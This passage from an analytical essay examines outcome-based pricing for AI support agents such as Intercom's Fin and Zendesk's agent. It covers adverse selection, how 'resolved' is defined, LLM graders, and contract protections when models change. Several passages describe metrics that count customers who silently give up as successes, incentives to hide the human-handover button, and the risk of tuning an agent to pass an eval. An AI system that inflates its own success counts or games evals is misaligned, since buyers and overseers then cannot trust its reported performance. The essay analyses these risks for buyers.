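Payment by results can also cause adverse selection, this time because the buyer knows more. Akerlof's example is medical insurance for people over 65. As premiums rise, healthy people drop out and the insurer is left with those who expect to claim. If a supplier offered both price plans, shops that expected muddled requests would choose payment by results and the others would choose the flat fee. At a success rate of 30%, each resolved request costs the supplier $1.00 in attempts, compared with $0.43 at 70%. The supplier might have to raise the price per result, which would drive away more of the customers whose requests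 are easy to resolve.

Buyers also bear the risk that volume will be higher than expected. Chargebee's *How Intercom built its outcome-based pricing model for AI* notes that support managers often know how many staff they need but not how many resolutions to expect. Intercom lets customers set a hard limit on usage. In January 2026, its rival Zendesk began requiring some customers who exceed their yearly allowance to choose between pausing the related features and paying automatically for the excess.

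### What counts as resolved?

These calculations assume that every case the shop pays for is really resolved. Des Traynor, a co-founder of Intercom, says in Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026) that the company charges "when we did the work properly". Its written terms are looser, because they count a conversation as resolved if the customer either confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. For firms using Fin with another help desk, a conversation also counts as resolved if the customer is silent for 24 hours.

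A customer who gives up in frustration therefore usually counts as a success. Intercom confirms this in Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. According to the same page, it also doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person at any point, unless a setting has Fin collect more information first and the customer then stops replying.

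One buyer, writing as bosbeest, works for a company that makes photography equipment for museums and theme parks. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (bosbeest, 2025), the buyer complained that Fin counted cases as resolved even when it had been completely wrong, a customer was in serious trouble, and bosbeest had stepped in to rescue the case before the customer asked for a person. In May 2025 bosbeest reported that Intercom had agreed to stop billing for such cases, but in June reported that it was going back on this. Under its published terms, Intercom still charges when a member of the buyer's staff joins before the customer has asked for more help.

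In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), Fin marked 16 of 40 tickets as resolved in four weeks, which would cost only $15.84 at the standard price. The more serious problem is that the buyer may use the resulting 40% success rate to decide how many staff to keep. If people had actually resolved four of those 16 tickets, the true rate would be 30%.

Zendesk uses a stricter test. It waits 72 hours to see whether the customer returns, and then a language model judges from the conversation whether the request was resolved. The company calls cases that pass "verified" and the others "contained". This catches some of the customers who left without a resolution, but it has the weaknesses of any model grader, and Zendesk itself runs the grader that affects how much it charges. The text of a conversation also can't show whether a refund reached the customer's bank.

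Neither method reliably detects when a customer gives up on the chat and telephones instead, a problem that a user raised on Intercom's forum in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). Intercom cancels the charge only if the customer returns to the same conversation. If a tenth of the shop's 840 "resolved" customers telephoned, the true success rate would be 63% instead of 70%, and staff would have 84 more requests to handle.

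Intercom has since begun billing for "outcomes", not only resolutions. These include carrying out a procedure that the buyer has set up to end with a handover to a person. Such a procedure may save staff time, for example by collecting the order number and a photograph of the damage. But it costs the same $0.99 as a resolved case, so a shop comparing two suppliers' prices has to check how many of the billed outcomes leave work for its staff.

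Payment by results also affects what suppliers try to improve. The economist Bengt Holmström showed that rewarding people for what is easy to measure can draw effort away from work that is harder to measure. In an example from Social Science Space, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creativity. If a user's silence counts as success, a supplier earns more when the button for reaching a person is hard to find. The fear of losing buyers discourages this, but only if buyers notice.

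The shop could write a better definition, in which a refund request counts as resolved if the payment records show the right refund or a justified refusal, and the customer doesn't contact the shop about that order again, by any route, for 14 days. The supplier can't see the shop's telephone calls, so the shop would have to share its records, and someone would have to judge which refusals were justified. Part of the specification problem remains, because the two sides have to agree in advance what a good result is, but that is a much smaller task than describing how the agent should behave in every situation.

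### When the supplier changes the model

According to OpenAI, Zendesk can evaluate, test and deploy a new model in less than 24 hours, so the system a shop tested in March may not be the one it uses in June. A contract can require notice of a change, a period of continued access to the old version, and a new run of the shop's own eval before the switch. Because model developers retire old versions, the supplier can't promise to keep one available indefinitely.

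Hart describes an arrangement from venture capital that would suit this problem. Founders keep control of a start-up while it does well, and investors gain control if earnings fall below an agreed level. Similarly, a supplier could change models freely as long as the agent's score on the shop's eval stayed above a threshold, and the shop could leave without penalty if the score fell below it.

The eval has to be large enough to avoid false alarms. Suppose the agent succeeds on 90% of requests and the two sides set the threshold at 87% of 500 test requests. If the new model is just as good, it has only about a 1% chance of falling below the threshold. If its true success rate has dropped to 84%, that chance is about 96%. The shop should keep some of the test requests private so the supplier can't tune the agent to pass them.

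A customer's right to end a contract is only as useful as the alternatives it has to the product. Large companies told MIT NANDA that they took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, compared with 90 days for the fastest medium-sized firms. On a one-year contract that starts with the pilot, a large company would have at most three months of full use before it had to decide whether to renew. If it left with 30 days' notice, it could spend eight months without a replacement. It may therefore need the supplier to keep the old service running for that long, or enough trained staff to do the work themselves.
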